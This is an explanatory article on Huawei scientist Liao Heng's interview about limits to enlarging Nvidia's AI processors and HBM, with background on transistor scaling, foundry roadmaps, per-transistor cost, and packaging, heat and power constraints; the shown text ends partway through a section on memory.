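# Huawei chip scientist Liao Heng on Nvidia's scaling limits and Huawei's way around US sanctions

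## The interview and the background needed to follow it

Liao Heng is the chief semiconductor scientist at Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, smartphones and processors for artificial intelligence (AI). In late July 2026, a Chinese interview show streamed a several-hour interview with him. Liao said that Nvidia, the American company that leads the world AI processor market, cannot keep building larger processors with ever more memory attached. He also described how Huawei tries to compete without the most advanced chipmaking machines, which US sanctions prevent it from obtaining. Bloomberg reported the interview in English on 4 August, and outlets in China and Taiwan ran versions of the story over the next two days.

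### The conversation and its guest

The host, Zhang Xiaojun, is a business journalist who covers Chinese technology companies. Conversations on her show, *张小珺Jùn 商业访谈录*, last two to seven hours, according to the podcast directory Pod Engine. Bloomberg, in a story that The Star ran as *Huawei’s top scientist warns of chip limit Nvidia will soon face*, called Zhang "a local influencer" and said the Liao interview lasted four hours. DeepTech's *华为半导体首席科学家罕见露面，谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary from 2 August, says it lasted nearly five.

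Zhang's show is in Chinese, so the English quotations are presumably Bloomberg's translation of a few remarks from a conversation of four or five hours. China Daily's *Western chip giants could hit their limits* (2026) repeats the main quotations in almost the same order, with much of the same connecting text, so it doesn't independently confirm them. DeepTech summarized the conversation in ten points and advised readers to watch the original. Those points don't include Liao's warning about ever larger processors, which made the headlines abroad.

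According to DeepTech, Liao entered a computer science class for gifted teenagers at Tsinghua University at 14 and later did postdoctoral work at Princeton. He began working on chips in 1997 at PMC-Sierra, a Canadian maker of storage chips. DeepTech describes him as a core founder of Ascend, Huawei's line of AI processors. *UB-mesh* (Liao, 2025), a set of his conference slides, lists him as chief scientist of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm. The slides cover how to connect from eight to a million chips so tightly that they form one computing system.

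Huawei's senior chip engineers seldom speak in public, and Liao gave Zhang three reasons for doing so. He wanted to look back over an engineer's story in case others could learn from it. He thought that students, colleagues and others in the industry lacked a full view of how it had developed over several decades. He was also anxious that the field would run out of people, because it has become hard, he said, to interest students in computer processor hardware, which astonished him. The interview was less of a one-off than the coverage suggested, because in September he sat beside Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, and took questions from the international press.

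### Chips and the companies that make them

A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch, and a modern processor contains billions of them. Factories build transistors on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut the wafer into rectangles called dies, each with its own circuit. Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre. For sixty years chipmakers have raised it by making transistors smaller, so that a die of the same size could do more work, usually at a lower cost and with less energy per operation.

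Each generation of chip manufacturing is called a process node and has a name such as 7nm or 5nm. The "nm" stands for nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre, but the number no longer matches the size of any feature on the chip. A lower number from the same manufacturer means a newer and denser process, but little else.

A lithography machine draws the circuit by projecting a pattern of light onto the wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them, and Chinese companies cannot buy them.

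Ordinary memory cannot deliver numbers as fast as an AI processor can multiply them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases this by stacking memory dies and placing the stack beside the processor. Advanced packaging then joins several processor dies and HBM stacks so closely that they work as one processor. When people speak of Nvidia's latest "chip", they usually mean this whole assembly.

HBM also has critics outside Huawei. Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, called it "hideous memory" in an October 2026 interview but granted that it was the best anyone could get, as 董 reported in *“芯片大佬”Pat Gelsinger*. He complained that HBM stores too little for the space it takes, that the length of the chip's edge limits how much data can pass, and that HBM uses a lot of power and tolerates heat badly. Gelsinger has invested in a start-up working on a replacement, so he is not a neutral judge either,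 but these are the kinds of problems that grow as a designer adds stacks.

Few companies do all of this themselves. Foundries manufacture chips that other companies design, an arrangement that TSMC of Taiwan pioneered. This arrangement exists largely because factories cost so much. 顾 (2026), in *一个参与创办中芯国际的人，重新审视中国AI造芯热*, recounts that SMIC, now China's leading foundry, started in Shanghai around 2000 with registered capital of one million dollars and a plan for three factories that would need about ten billion yuan. A design company that pays a foundry to make its chips doesn't have to raise such sums. 顾 counts Nvidia and SMIC among the companies that grew out of this division of labour.

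Nvidia designs processors and TSMC manufactures them. Xie Zhifeng, one of SMIC's founders, told 王 (2026), in *独家对话谢志峰（上）*, that Nvidia owes its success in part to TSMC's leaders, and that TSMC gives customers guidance on what to build as well as the capacity to build it. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, as do its rivals Intel and Samsung. Huawei is part of a second, shorter supply chain. It designs Ascend processors and Kirin smartphone chips, and has relied on SMIC, which has no EUV machines, since sanctions cut it off from foreign foundries. Huawei competes with Nvidia, and SMIC with TSMC, but only TSMC's side can get ASML's best equipment. Liao expects the split to deepen. He told Zhang that even without a serious clash, each side must build complete manufacturing and supply capabilities of its own.

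The two chains differ greatly in size. *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. At the September press session, summarised in a company release (Huawei, 2026), Xu said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia within China, though he also said that data on Nvidia's market share there was hard to collect. The two statements are compatible because US export controls have pushed Nvidia's best products out of China and because Huawei, by Xu's account, cannot make enough processors even for its home market.

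### Two claims under one headline

In his most quoted remarks, Liao said "there has to be a limit" to how far Nvidia and its peers can "scale up with ever-increasing compute die and more HBM". A compute die does arithmetic rather than storing data. He said the industry was still pushing, "but once they cross that physical limit, there will be an avalanche".

Bloomberg placed these words next to a different argument, which it gave only in paraphrase: that the long practice of shrinking transistors is running out of room. It then read the quotation as a sign that Liao shares a common view about foundries, namely that they may hit a wall in making each transistor smaller. That may well be his view. It is not what the quoted words are about, and a line of arithmetic shows the gap. The number of transistors in a processor is

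$$N = d \times A$$

where *d* is the transistor density and *A* is the total area of the compute dies inside. To double *N*, a designer can move to a node with twice the density, or stay at the same node and join two dies where there was one. The claim that transistors cannot shrink much further is about *d*. The claim that processors cannot grow much larger is about *A*, and about the memory that has to grow along with it.

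Either claim could be true while the other is false. Foundries might keep shrinking transistors for another decade while heat, power supply or the difficulty of packaging stops processors from getting bigger. Or shrinking might stall tomorrow while there is still plenty of room to add dies. Evidence on density comes from what TSMC, Intel and Samsung plan and deliver, and evidence on size comes from packaging, cooling and the supply of HBM. But if *d* stops rising, all further growth in *N* has to come from *A*, so processors would reach any limit on size sooner.

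The two limits would also affect the companies differently. A limit on density would help Huawei, which already uses less dense silicon than Nvidia, because Nvidia would stop pulling ahead. A limit on size would suit Huawei much less. With a lower *d*, it needs a larger *A* to fit the same number of transistors into one processor, so it should reach that limit before Nvidia does. Liao's warning, as he worded it, therefore helps Huawei only if many separate processors can do the work of one big one.

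Most of the coverage conflated two issues, the end of transistor shrinking and the size of Nvidia's processors. The Next Web's *Huawei scientist says Nvidia will soon hit the same chip wall* described a single physical limit on chip performance, shared by Nvidia and Huawei. *韬定律让中国芯片有了另一条路* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, moved back and forth between the two issues as though one proved the other. DIGITIMES's *華為首席科學家拋「18層寶塔」理論 稱AI晶片競爭將轉向全鏈路較量* (2026) discussed only shrinking, and reported Liao as saying that the industry was gradually nearing both a physical and an economic bottleneck.

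In DeepTech's account, Liao said that smaller nodes stopped paying off economically somewhere around 16nm and 7nm, while performance and energy efficiency kept improving. Newer transistors would then be still better but no longer cheaper, which is a much milder claim than that shrinking has reached a hard limit. It matches the argument that Huawei's head of semiconductors, He Tingbo, made in a paper that July. The paper, translated into Chinese by ZeR0 (2026) in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文*, argues that returns from pure shrinking have flattened and that the cost of each transistor has stopped falling at the most advanced nodes. If DeepTech reports him correctly, Liao's complaint about shrinking is primarily about money, and the physical limit in his quotation belongs to the other claim.

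The coverage doesn't quote Liao saying when Nvidia will reach its limits. The word "soon" comes from the reporters. Bloomberg's story says that shrinking "will soon run out of runway", but it describes the limits facing Nvidia only as "looming". The Star's headline then applied "soon" to Nvidia. The same article describes a wider opinion, which Liao is supposed to share, that foundries will "eventually" hit a wall. DeepTech's ten points don't give a date for a physical limit either. As it stands, the warning is a forecast without a deadline, so no single new Nvidia product could refute it.

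"Avalanche" is just as ambiguous. 快科技 took it to mean that progress across the whole semiconductor industry would stop. It could equally mean that manufacturing costs rise uncontrollably once a processor passes a certain size, or that demand and share prices collapse. DeepTech's summary gives some support to the last reading, since Liao warns there of a bubble in AI computing and expects a few dominant model companies to eventually squeeze their chip suppliers' profits. But none of the published quotations connect those remarks to the avalanche, so choosing between the readings is guesswork.

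### Huawei's strategy and Liao's stake in the argument

Huawei's answer to its own constraints has four parts. First, under what it calls the Tau Scaling Law, it measures progress by how much it reduces signal delay (tau), and it focuses on shortening signal paths rather than shrinking transistors. Second, it uses a method called LogicFolding to split one circuit across two dies bonded face to face, so that parts that would be far apart on a flat die sit one above the other. Third, it links thousands of Ascend processors into clusters that work as a single computer, using their number to make up for what each processor lacks. Fourth, it designs chips together with the developers of AI models so that the models need less computation. Liao compares this kind of cooperation to an 18-level pagoda, with raw materials at the bottom and applications at the top. Li (2026), in *Huawei's 18-tier pagoda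 challenges Nvidia's chip-scaling playbook*, sums up the company's position as a bet on system architecture, faster data movement and closer coordination between chips, software and models.

According to DeepTech, Liao accepts that a single Ascend processor falls short of Nvidia's and looks to clusters of processors to offset the gap. Xu made a similar concession in September, saying that Chinese chips "may be less advanced" but that their supply is assured.

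Liao works for a direct competitor of Nvidia, the company he was warning about. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new recruits that the company's goal in computing is to become Nvidia. The Next Web pointed out that a company that cannot buy the best lithography machines benefits if people believe the progress those machines allow is about to end for everybody, because the gap it cannot close today then looks temporary. Liao also has a personal stake, since he researches how to connect many chips into one system, and that work becomes more valuable as single processors become harder to enlarge.

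None of this makes him wrong. Engineers with no tie to Huawei also doubt that shrinking can go on for long, and Liao has spent nearly thirty years on the problems he was describing. But his claims need evidence beyond his own authority. He proposed one test. He told Zhang that later in 2026, research firms such as SemiAnalysis and TechInsights would take apart Huawei's first phone chip with LogicFolding, which would show how far the approach narrows the gap. That is a fair test of Huawei's method, but a good phone chip would not show whether Nvidia's processors are anywhere near a limit.

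## How much further transistors can shrink

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year, and he predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. Engineers call the trend Moore's law, though it is not a law of physics. Moore was counting the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, so his claim covered cost as well as number. Liao's complaint about shrinking transistors depends on separating cost from number.

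For about thirty years, smaller transistors also used proportionally less power. This second trend is called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who set it out with colleagues in 1974. A transistor that keeps switching uses power of about

$$P = C V^2 f$$

where *C* is its capacitance (the charge needed to switch it, per volt), *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the number of switches per second. Suppose a designer shrinks every dimension by a factor κ and lowers the voltage by the same factor. Then *C* and *V* each fall to 1/κ of their old value while *f* can rise by κ, so each transistor needs only 1/κ² as much power. Since κ² as many transistors now fit into each square millimetre, the power per square millimetre stays the same. A classic generation had a κ of about 1.4, which meant twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, with no extra heat.

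Dennard scaling ended around 2005 because the voltage stopped falling. A transistor switches off when the voltage on its gate drops below a threshold, but a little current still leaks through. At room temperature, the threshold of a conventional transistor must rise by at least about 60 millivolts to cut that leakage tenfold, and real transistors need slightly more. *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026), a preview of papers at a leading chip conference, describes experimental IBM transistors that need about 70 millivolts. At that rate, lowering the threshold by 200 millivolts would multiply the leakage by about 700.

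So the threshold and supply voltages had to stay roughly the same. With *V* fixed, under the formula, power per square millimetre doubles each generation if clock speeds keep rising, so designers stopped raising them. They added more processor cores instead, and accepted that parts of a chip must stay switched off at any moment to keep it cool. Transistors kept shrinking for another two decades.

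### What resists shrinking

Manufacturers have limited leakage by changing the transistor's shape. In a flat transistor, the gate lies on top of the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current, and has little control over current that flows deeper in the silicon. FinFETs, which spread in the early 2010s, stand the channel on edge so that the gate covers three sides. Gate-all-around transistors split the channel into thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. TSMC adopted this design with N2, its 2nm node, which entered production in late 2025.

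Memory has been harder to shrink. A processor keeps its most urgently needed data in SRAM, a fast memory built on the same die as the logic, usually with six transistors per bit. According to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026), TSMC's SRAM cells have hardly shrunk since its N5 node in 2020, and the coming A14 node would cut their area by nearly 20%. If the cells had halved in area every two years since 2020, they would be one-sixteenth the size by 2028, when A14 is due.

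The new cell will measure less than 0.017 square micrometres, the smallest yet, according to *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The site also reported that TSMC said at a forum in Munich in November that A14 would hold 48 megabits per square millimetre, 1.28 times as much as N2P, its improved version of N2. That implies about 37.5 megabits per square millimetre for N2P, which is consistent with the 37.4 that the VLSI Symposium preview gives for a TSMC test chip at 2nm.

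Memory that is hard to shrink limits how much the whole chip can shrink. *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) explains that TSMC's figures for "chip density" assume a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. If the logic shrank to half its area and nothing else changed, the chip would still take up 75% of its old area, so doubling the logic density would raise the chip density by only a third. TSMC's promises for A14 also imply that the analog part barely shrinks, because logic at 1.23 times the density and SRAM at 1.28 times already account for nearly all of the promised 1.2 times overall.

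Halving a wire's width and height quadruples its resistance per millimetre, and in the narrowest wires electrons also lose energy by scattering off the sides. Huawei's own strategy starts from the resulting signal delay. Wires that deliver power also compete with signal wires for the space above the transistors, so TSMC's A16 process moves the power supply to the back of the wafer. IT之家 describes A16 as essentially N2P with this one change, so the 8% to 10% increase in chip density that TSMC promises gives an idea of how much room the power wires were taking up.

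The last obstacle is printing the pattern. The finest line a lithography machine can draw in one exposure is about

$$k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where λ is the wavelength of the light, *NA* is the numerical aperture (the width of the cone of light that the optics can gather) and *k₁* is a factor that depends on the process, here about 0.32. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Today's machines have an aperture of 0.33, which gives 13 nanometres. To print anything finer, a factory has to split the pattern over two or more exposures, and each one adds further steps of coating, aligning and etching. ASML's newer High-NA machines raise the aperture to 0.55 and bring the limit down to 8 nanometres, but they cost $400 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*.

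### The plans for 2026 to 2033

An imminent end to shrinking should show up in the foundries' plans, because their customers begin designing chips years before a node is ready. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that developing a generation like A14, building the factories and reaching volume production now takes five to seven years, according to TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026). TSMC's dated plans run to 2029 for nodes and to 2033 for lithography.

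The table lists the gains promised by the manufacturers, and most of the figures are upper bounds. A designer can get the full speed gain or the full power saving, but not both. The figures for A16 and 18A-P come from the VLSI Symposium preview, and those for A14 come from Tom's Hardware. TSMC (2026) announced N2U and A13 in April.

| Node | Compared with | Production | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | Density |
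|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC A16 | N2P | late 2026 or 2027 | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | 1.08–1.10× (chip) |
| TSMC N2U | N2P | 2028 | 3–4% higher | 8–10% lower | 1.02–1.03× (logic) |
| TSMC A14 | N2 | 2028 | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 1.20× (chip), 1.23× (logic) |
| TSMC A13 | A14 | 2029 | no figure | no figure | 1.06× (from 6% less area) |
| Intel 18A-P | 18A | no date given | 9% higher | over 18% more efficient | no figure |

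A16's schedule may have slipped a little. The VLSI Symposium preview put mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026, while TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) relayed a report in April that volume production would wait until 2027. TSMC said in Munich that the process was ready in 2026, that volume production would start around the end of the year to suit customers' schedules, and that the first chips would appear about a year later, which makes the two dates easier to reconcile. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer, for its Feynman generation of processors. IT之家 notes that A16 takes extra design work and mainly benefits large, power-hungry chips, so for now only AI companies want it.

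A14 appears to be on schedule. Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* that TSMC has released version 0.9 of the design kit, a sign that the process is broadly ready for designers. The promised gain over N2P is 14% more speed or 23% less power, a little smaller than the gain over the older N2. The table also shows how A14 compares with Dennard scaling. A14 fits 20% more transistors into each square millimetre than N2, and the same area gives off 10% to 16% less heat at N2's speed but about 20% more if the designer takes the extra speed.

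TSMC will reach A13 and A12, a version of A14 with power delivered from the back, without High-NA machines. It plans to start using High-NA machines in volume production in 2030. They print half the area at a time that today's machines do, so TSMC also wants masks (the plates that carry the pattern) twice as long as today's. It plans a pilot line for these masks in 2031 and production by 2033. By the resolution formula alone, improving the resolution from 13 to 8 nanometres would allow about 2.6 times as many features in the same area. TSMC's nodes are improving by far less, so the optics can't be what determines how fast they improve.

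Intel received the first High-NA machine in late 2023 and intends to use the technology for 14A, the node after 18A. In 2025 it promised that 14A would deliver 15% to 20% better performance per watt than 18A and about 1.3 times the density. That year, Samsung delayed its own 1.4nm-class node from 2027 to 2029.

After that, the foundries expect to build upwards. Logic circuits pair two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which now sit side by side. A complementary FET, or CFET, stacks one on top of the other within the same die, so the pair takes up much less area. (Huawei's LogicFolding, by contrast, joins two finished dies.) In June 2026 Samsung was due to present CFETs with 42 nanometres between neighbouring gates, the tightest spacing so far. Intel was due to present working inverters, the simplest logic circuit, at 45 nanometres. The Belgian research centre imec had transistors with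 channels made of materials a few atoms thick, built with EUV and factory-scale processes. These are laboratory results without production dates, and some may never reach a factory. But 42 nanometres is still about 77 repeats of silicon's crystal lattice, so transistors are further from running out of atoms than a node name like "1.4nm" suggests.

### What a transistor costs

To check Liao's reported view that shrinking stopped paying off around 16nm and 7nm, one needs the manufacturing cost of a single transistor:

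$$c = \frac{W}{A_w \times Y \times d}$$

Here *W* is the price of a wafer, *A_w* its area (about 70,700 square millimetres for a standard 300-millimetre wafer), *Y* the share of dies that work and *d* the transistor density. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but in 2020 Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated them from financial data. The next table combines their estimates with commonly cited peak densities for TSMC's logic, assuming that every die works and none of the wafer is wasted.

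| Node | Estimated wafer price | Transistors per mm² | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16nm | $3,984 | 28.9 million | $1.95 |
| 7nm | $9,346 | 91.2 million | $1.45 |
| 5nm | $16,988 | 171.3 million | $1.40 |

Real transistors cost more, since no factory has perfect yields and no chip is packed at peak density throughout, but the comparison between nodes is what matters. The cost fell by about 26% from 16nm to 7nm. It fell by 3% from 7nm to 5nm, which is too small a change to be meaningful given the quality of the data. If the true 5nm price was 10% lower than the estimate, the cost fell by 13%, and if it was 10% higher, the cost rose by 6%. In Khan and Mann's own model, which allowed for yield, the price of a large processor fell from $331 at 16nm to $233 at 7nm, then rose slightly to $238 at 5nm.

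So the saving seems to have ended around 7nm, not as early as 16nm. But DeepTech summarised Liao's remark in a single line, and he may have meant that the benefit was fading between those nodes. The formula also leaves out design costs. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, Huawei's He Tingbo puts the cost of designing one leading-edge chip at more than a billion dollars. That adds about $100 per chip if ten million are made, but about $1,000 if only a million are made, which few products other than AI processors could bear.

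There are no reliable public prices for the newer nodes, but the density gains limit how much a wafer's price can rise before the cost per transistor stops falling. If yields are equal, that limit is 20% for A14 over N2, 8% to 10% for A16 over N2P, and 6% for A13 over A14. By the estimates above, the step from 7nm to 5nm raised the wafer price by 82%, but it also nearly doubled the density, which was enough to offset the rise. A price rise even a third as large would make A14 transistors more expensive than N2 transistors.

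Prices are also rising on nodes that haven't changed. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) forecast a 15% increase in the second half of 2026, with TSMC unable to meet demand despite making 160,000 to 175,000 3nm wafers a month. If density stays the same, that increase raises the cost of each transistor by 15%. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reported planned rises for 2027 of 5% to 10% on advanced nodes, plus a premium of 10% to 15% for customers who want more high-performance capacity than they first ordered. By November, Taiwanese chip designers were receiving notices of higher foundry prices, and TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that increases could reach 20%.

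These increases reflect demand for AI processors as much as the difficulty of making small transistors. TSMC can charge more because its customers have no alternative supplier. Equipment is also scarce. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview that ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year and will struggle to pass 100 by 2030. Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research institution! SemiAnalysis founder* (2026) transcribes the interview, in which he also calculated that a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Rubin processors needs about two million EUV exposures, or the output of three and a half machines. Patel expects the supply of these machines to become the main constraint on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. This would limit how many advanced chips the world can make, whatever the size of their transistors, and nodes that need more exposures per wafer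 would tighten the limit.

Xu asked in May why companies wouldn't use 7nm-class technology if Huawei's design method let them make chips at lower cost, as CGTN (2026) reported. The estimates partly support him, because they show that a 7nm transistor cost about as much as a 5nm one. But they apply to TSMC's factories, and SMIC's costs may differ. Staying at 7nm also means giving up the speed improvements and power savings of every later node, and without those power savings a data centre's electricity bill would be higher.

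### How close the wall is

People have been predicting the end of Moore's law for nearly as long as the law has existed. Microsoft's *The end of Moore's law?*, an undated post from when 14nm was the newest node, accepted that a physical limit exists and noted that technologists disagreed about how near it was, as they still do. It also said that shrinking was getting more expensive but that prices weren't rising, though they have risen since.

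Some of the firmest statements that Moore's law is over come from Nvidia. Bill Dally, its chief scientist, argued as early as 2010 that the law no longer delivered faster processors, because power use had stopped falling as transistors shrank. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the chief executive, defended the prices of new graphics cards by saying "Moore's Law's dead", and called the idea that chips get cheaper over time a thing of the past. Huang had expensive products to justify and Liao has a shortage of advanced machines to explain, but the price estimates support their shared view of the economics.

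An end to shrinking would remove one of the smaller sources of Nvidia's past gains. At a conference in 2023, Nvidia's Dally said the speed at which a single Nvidia processor runs AI models had risen a thousandfold in ten years, and he credited smaller transistors with only a factor of 2.5. Simpler number formats contributed a factor of 16, more powerful instructions 12.5, and skipping multiplications by zero 2. The gains from simpler number formats will run out too, since Nvidia had already gone from 32 bits to 4 by 2024.

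The evidence shows a severe slowdown in density growth but no hard limit, at least before the early 2030s. Between TSMC's 16nm node in 2015 and its 5nm node in 2020, peak logic density rose almost sixfold, doubling about every two years. TSMC's figures imply that chip density will rise by only about 28% in total from N2 in late 2025 to A13 in 2029. At that rate, chip density would take about eleven years to double, and logic density about ten. Speed and efficiency are still improving by useful amounts, but the cost per transistor is flat or rising. Liao's milder claim, as DeepTech reported it, therefore holds up well, apart from the early date. The roadmaps don't support Bloomberg's stronger paraphrase, that shrinking "will soon run out of runway". With density growing by about 6% a year, a company that wants twice as many transistors in its next processor has to get nearly all of the extra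 ones by using more silicon.

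## How large an AI processor and its memory can become

Lithography machines print a wafer one rectangle at a time, and the largest rectangle they can print today measures 26 by 33 millimetres. Its area, 858 square millimetres, is called the reticle limit ("reticle" is another word for the mask), and an ordinary die can't exceed it. Nvidia came close to this limit years ago, with a die of 826 square millimetres in its A100 processor of 2020 and one of 814 in the H100 of 2022. The High-NA machines that TSMC wants to use from 2030 will lower the limit to 429 square millimetres until larger masks arrive.

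Nvidia had to use more than one die to put more silicon into one processor. Its Blackwell generation, which began shipping in late 2024, joins two dies with a 10-terabyte-per-second link, fast enough for software to treat them as one processor. Blackwell and the 2026 generation, Rubin, both use two dies, each near the reticle limit, according to Lockwood, who keeps public notes on such processors.

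The dies and the HBM stacks lie side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that one HBM stack needs more than 1,000 wires to the processor next to it, too many for an ordinary circuit board. The interposer sits on a substrate, a stiff board of resin and glass fibre that connects the package to the server. TSMC calls this kind of packaging CoWoS. In CoWoS-L, the version for Nvidia's largest processors, small silicon bridges in the interposer carry the densest connections, and the rest of the interposer is made of cheaper organic material.

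### Nvidia's roadmap, and a step back

Most of the figures in this table are Nvidia's own. Rubin's transistor count comes from Mujtaba (2026), *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*. Its power figure is only a rough guide because it comes from an anonymous blog post, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform Deep Dive*. The transistor counts for Rubin Ultra are based on the assumption that its dies match Rubin's.

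| Processor | Compute dies | Transistors | HBM stacks | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 1 | 54 billion | 5 | 80 GB | 400 W |
| H100 (2022) | 1 | 80 billion | 5 | 80 GB | 700 W |
| B200, Blackwell (2024) | 2 | 208 billion | 8 | 192 GB | 1,000–1,200 W |
| B300, Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 2 | 208 billion | 8 | 288 GB | up to 1,400 W |
| Rubin (2026) | 2 | 336 billion | 8 | 288 GB | about 1,800 W |
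| Rubin Ultra (2027), as shown in March 2026 | 4 | about 672 billion | 16 | 1 TB | no figure |
| Rubin Ultra (2027), as later reported | 2 | about 336 billion | 8 | unsettled | no figure |

The number of transistors is density times area, so the table shows where each gain came from. From the H100 to the B200 the count rose 2.6-fold, with a factor of about 2 from the second die and 1.3 from density. Rubin added another 62%, all from density, because it moved to a 3nm-class process and kept two dies. Rubin Ultra was supposed to double the count through area alone. Its design, with twice the compute dies and twice the HBM stacks, was the kind Liao was warning about.

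Nvidia showed its Rubin Ultra hardware at its conference in March 2026. Each package was to hold four dies of about 800 square millimetres, according to heise's *Kyber Rack* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* called it the first AI processor with a terabyte of HBM. Within weeks, Taiwan's Commercial Times reported that foundry planning was still based on two dies, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026). At the end of June, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version over "manufacturing execution concerns". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* estimated that the replacement would be about half as powerful.

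Nvidia has confirmed none of this. When Tom's Hardware asked in July about a related delay, the company replied "Our roadmap is intact" and didn't say whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one. A week later, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin machines but didn't address the rumoured delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

Liao's interview came out about a month after the SemiAnalysis report. By then the trade press had already described Nvidia backing away from a package with more dies and more HBM, so his warning wasn't much of a prediction. But that coverage means the best evidence for his claim comes from outside Huawei.

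The generation after that, Feynman, is due in 2028. Nvidia hasn't published its die count. TSMC's density figures imply that A16, the node reportedly chosen for Feynman, fits roughly 20% more transistors per square millimetre than Rubin's process, so a Feynman with two dies would have about 400 billion. Nvidia may also be looking beyond TSMC for packaging. Mujtaba (2026), in *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA*, reported in July that Intel was close to a contract covering packaging and some wafers for Feynman.

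### Area, warping, heat and power

According to Nystedt (2026), an analyst who relayed the Taiwanese reports, the original Rubin Ultra package would have measured 7.5 to 8 times the reticle limit. That is about 6,400 to 6,900 square millimetres, or a square with sides of just over 80 millimetres. TSMC builds these packages on round 300-millimetre wafers. Geometrically, at most seven squares of 7.5 reticles fit on one wafer, covering 64% of it. At 14 reticles, only three fit, covering 51%. The cost of a package therefore rises faster than its area, which is one reason packaging companies are developing large rectangular panels to replace the wafers.

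Warping is a harder problem. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree of warming, and organic substrates by roughly 15. If a package 80 millimetres wide cools by 200°C after soldering, the substrate tries to shrink by about 0.2 millimetres more than the silicon. The solder holds the layers together, so the whole package bends. For a gentle bend of radius *R*, a package of length *L* bows by

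$$h \approx \frac{L^2}{8R}$$

which means that a package twice as long bows four times as much, if the materials and thickness stay the same. The solder joints are only a fraction of a millimetre tall, and those near the edge fail when the bow exceeds what they can absorb. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* names warping in CoWoS-L as the trouble with the four-die version.

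Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, has described the same difficulty. On the investment podcast BG2 in October 2026, he said that packages keep getting larger, that the necessary precision is hard to achieve with organic materials, and that differences in thermal expansion make warping and defects extremely hard to handle. *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息？* (砺石, 2026) gives a detailed account of the conversation. Huang thus agrees with Liao that larger packages cause physical problems, though he presented these as a constraint on supply and didn't call them a limit.

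Heat is demanding but less of a barrier. If Rubin uses 1,800 watts, it gives off about as much heat as an 18-centimetre hotplate, from compute dies with one-sixteenth of the hotplate's area. Adding more dies beside the first two would barely change the heat per square millimetre, but it would increase the total, so the cooling system would need more water. Carrying away 1,800 watts takes about 2.6 litres a minute if the water warms by 10°C, and twice the power takes twice the flow. Memory makes cooling harder because it tolerates heat badly and has to sit right next to the hottest silicon. Wccftech reported that a redesigned heat spreader, the processor's metal lid, delayed production of the standard Rubin.

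Power delivery scales in a similar way. The transistors run at less than one volt, and at 0.8 volts, 1,800 watts requires 2,250 amperes. The circuits that step the voltage down must sit close to the processor because losses in a wire rise with the square of the current. They already crowd the board around each Rubin processor, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. Further from the processor, engineers can use higher voltages. 董 reported that Gelsinger called the return of direct current to data centres, at 800 volts, "Edison's revenge". A 600-kilowatt rack, the size Nvidia announced for Rubin Ultra in 2025, would need about 11,000 amperes at the usual 54 volts but only 750 at 800 volts.

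### Memory as the tighter constraint

HBM has to sit right beside a compute die, and space along the die's edges is limited. Patel and colleagues explain that two edges are available for memory, while the other two carry connections to the outside. Joining dies uses up some of these edges. Each die in a row keeps at least two free edges, but a row makes a long package, which bows more. A compact block of 16 dies would bow less, but the four in the middle would have no free edges.

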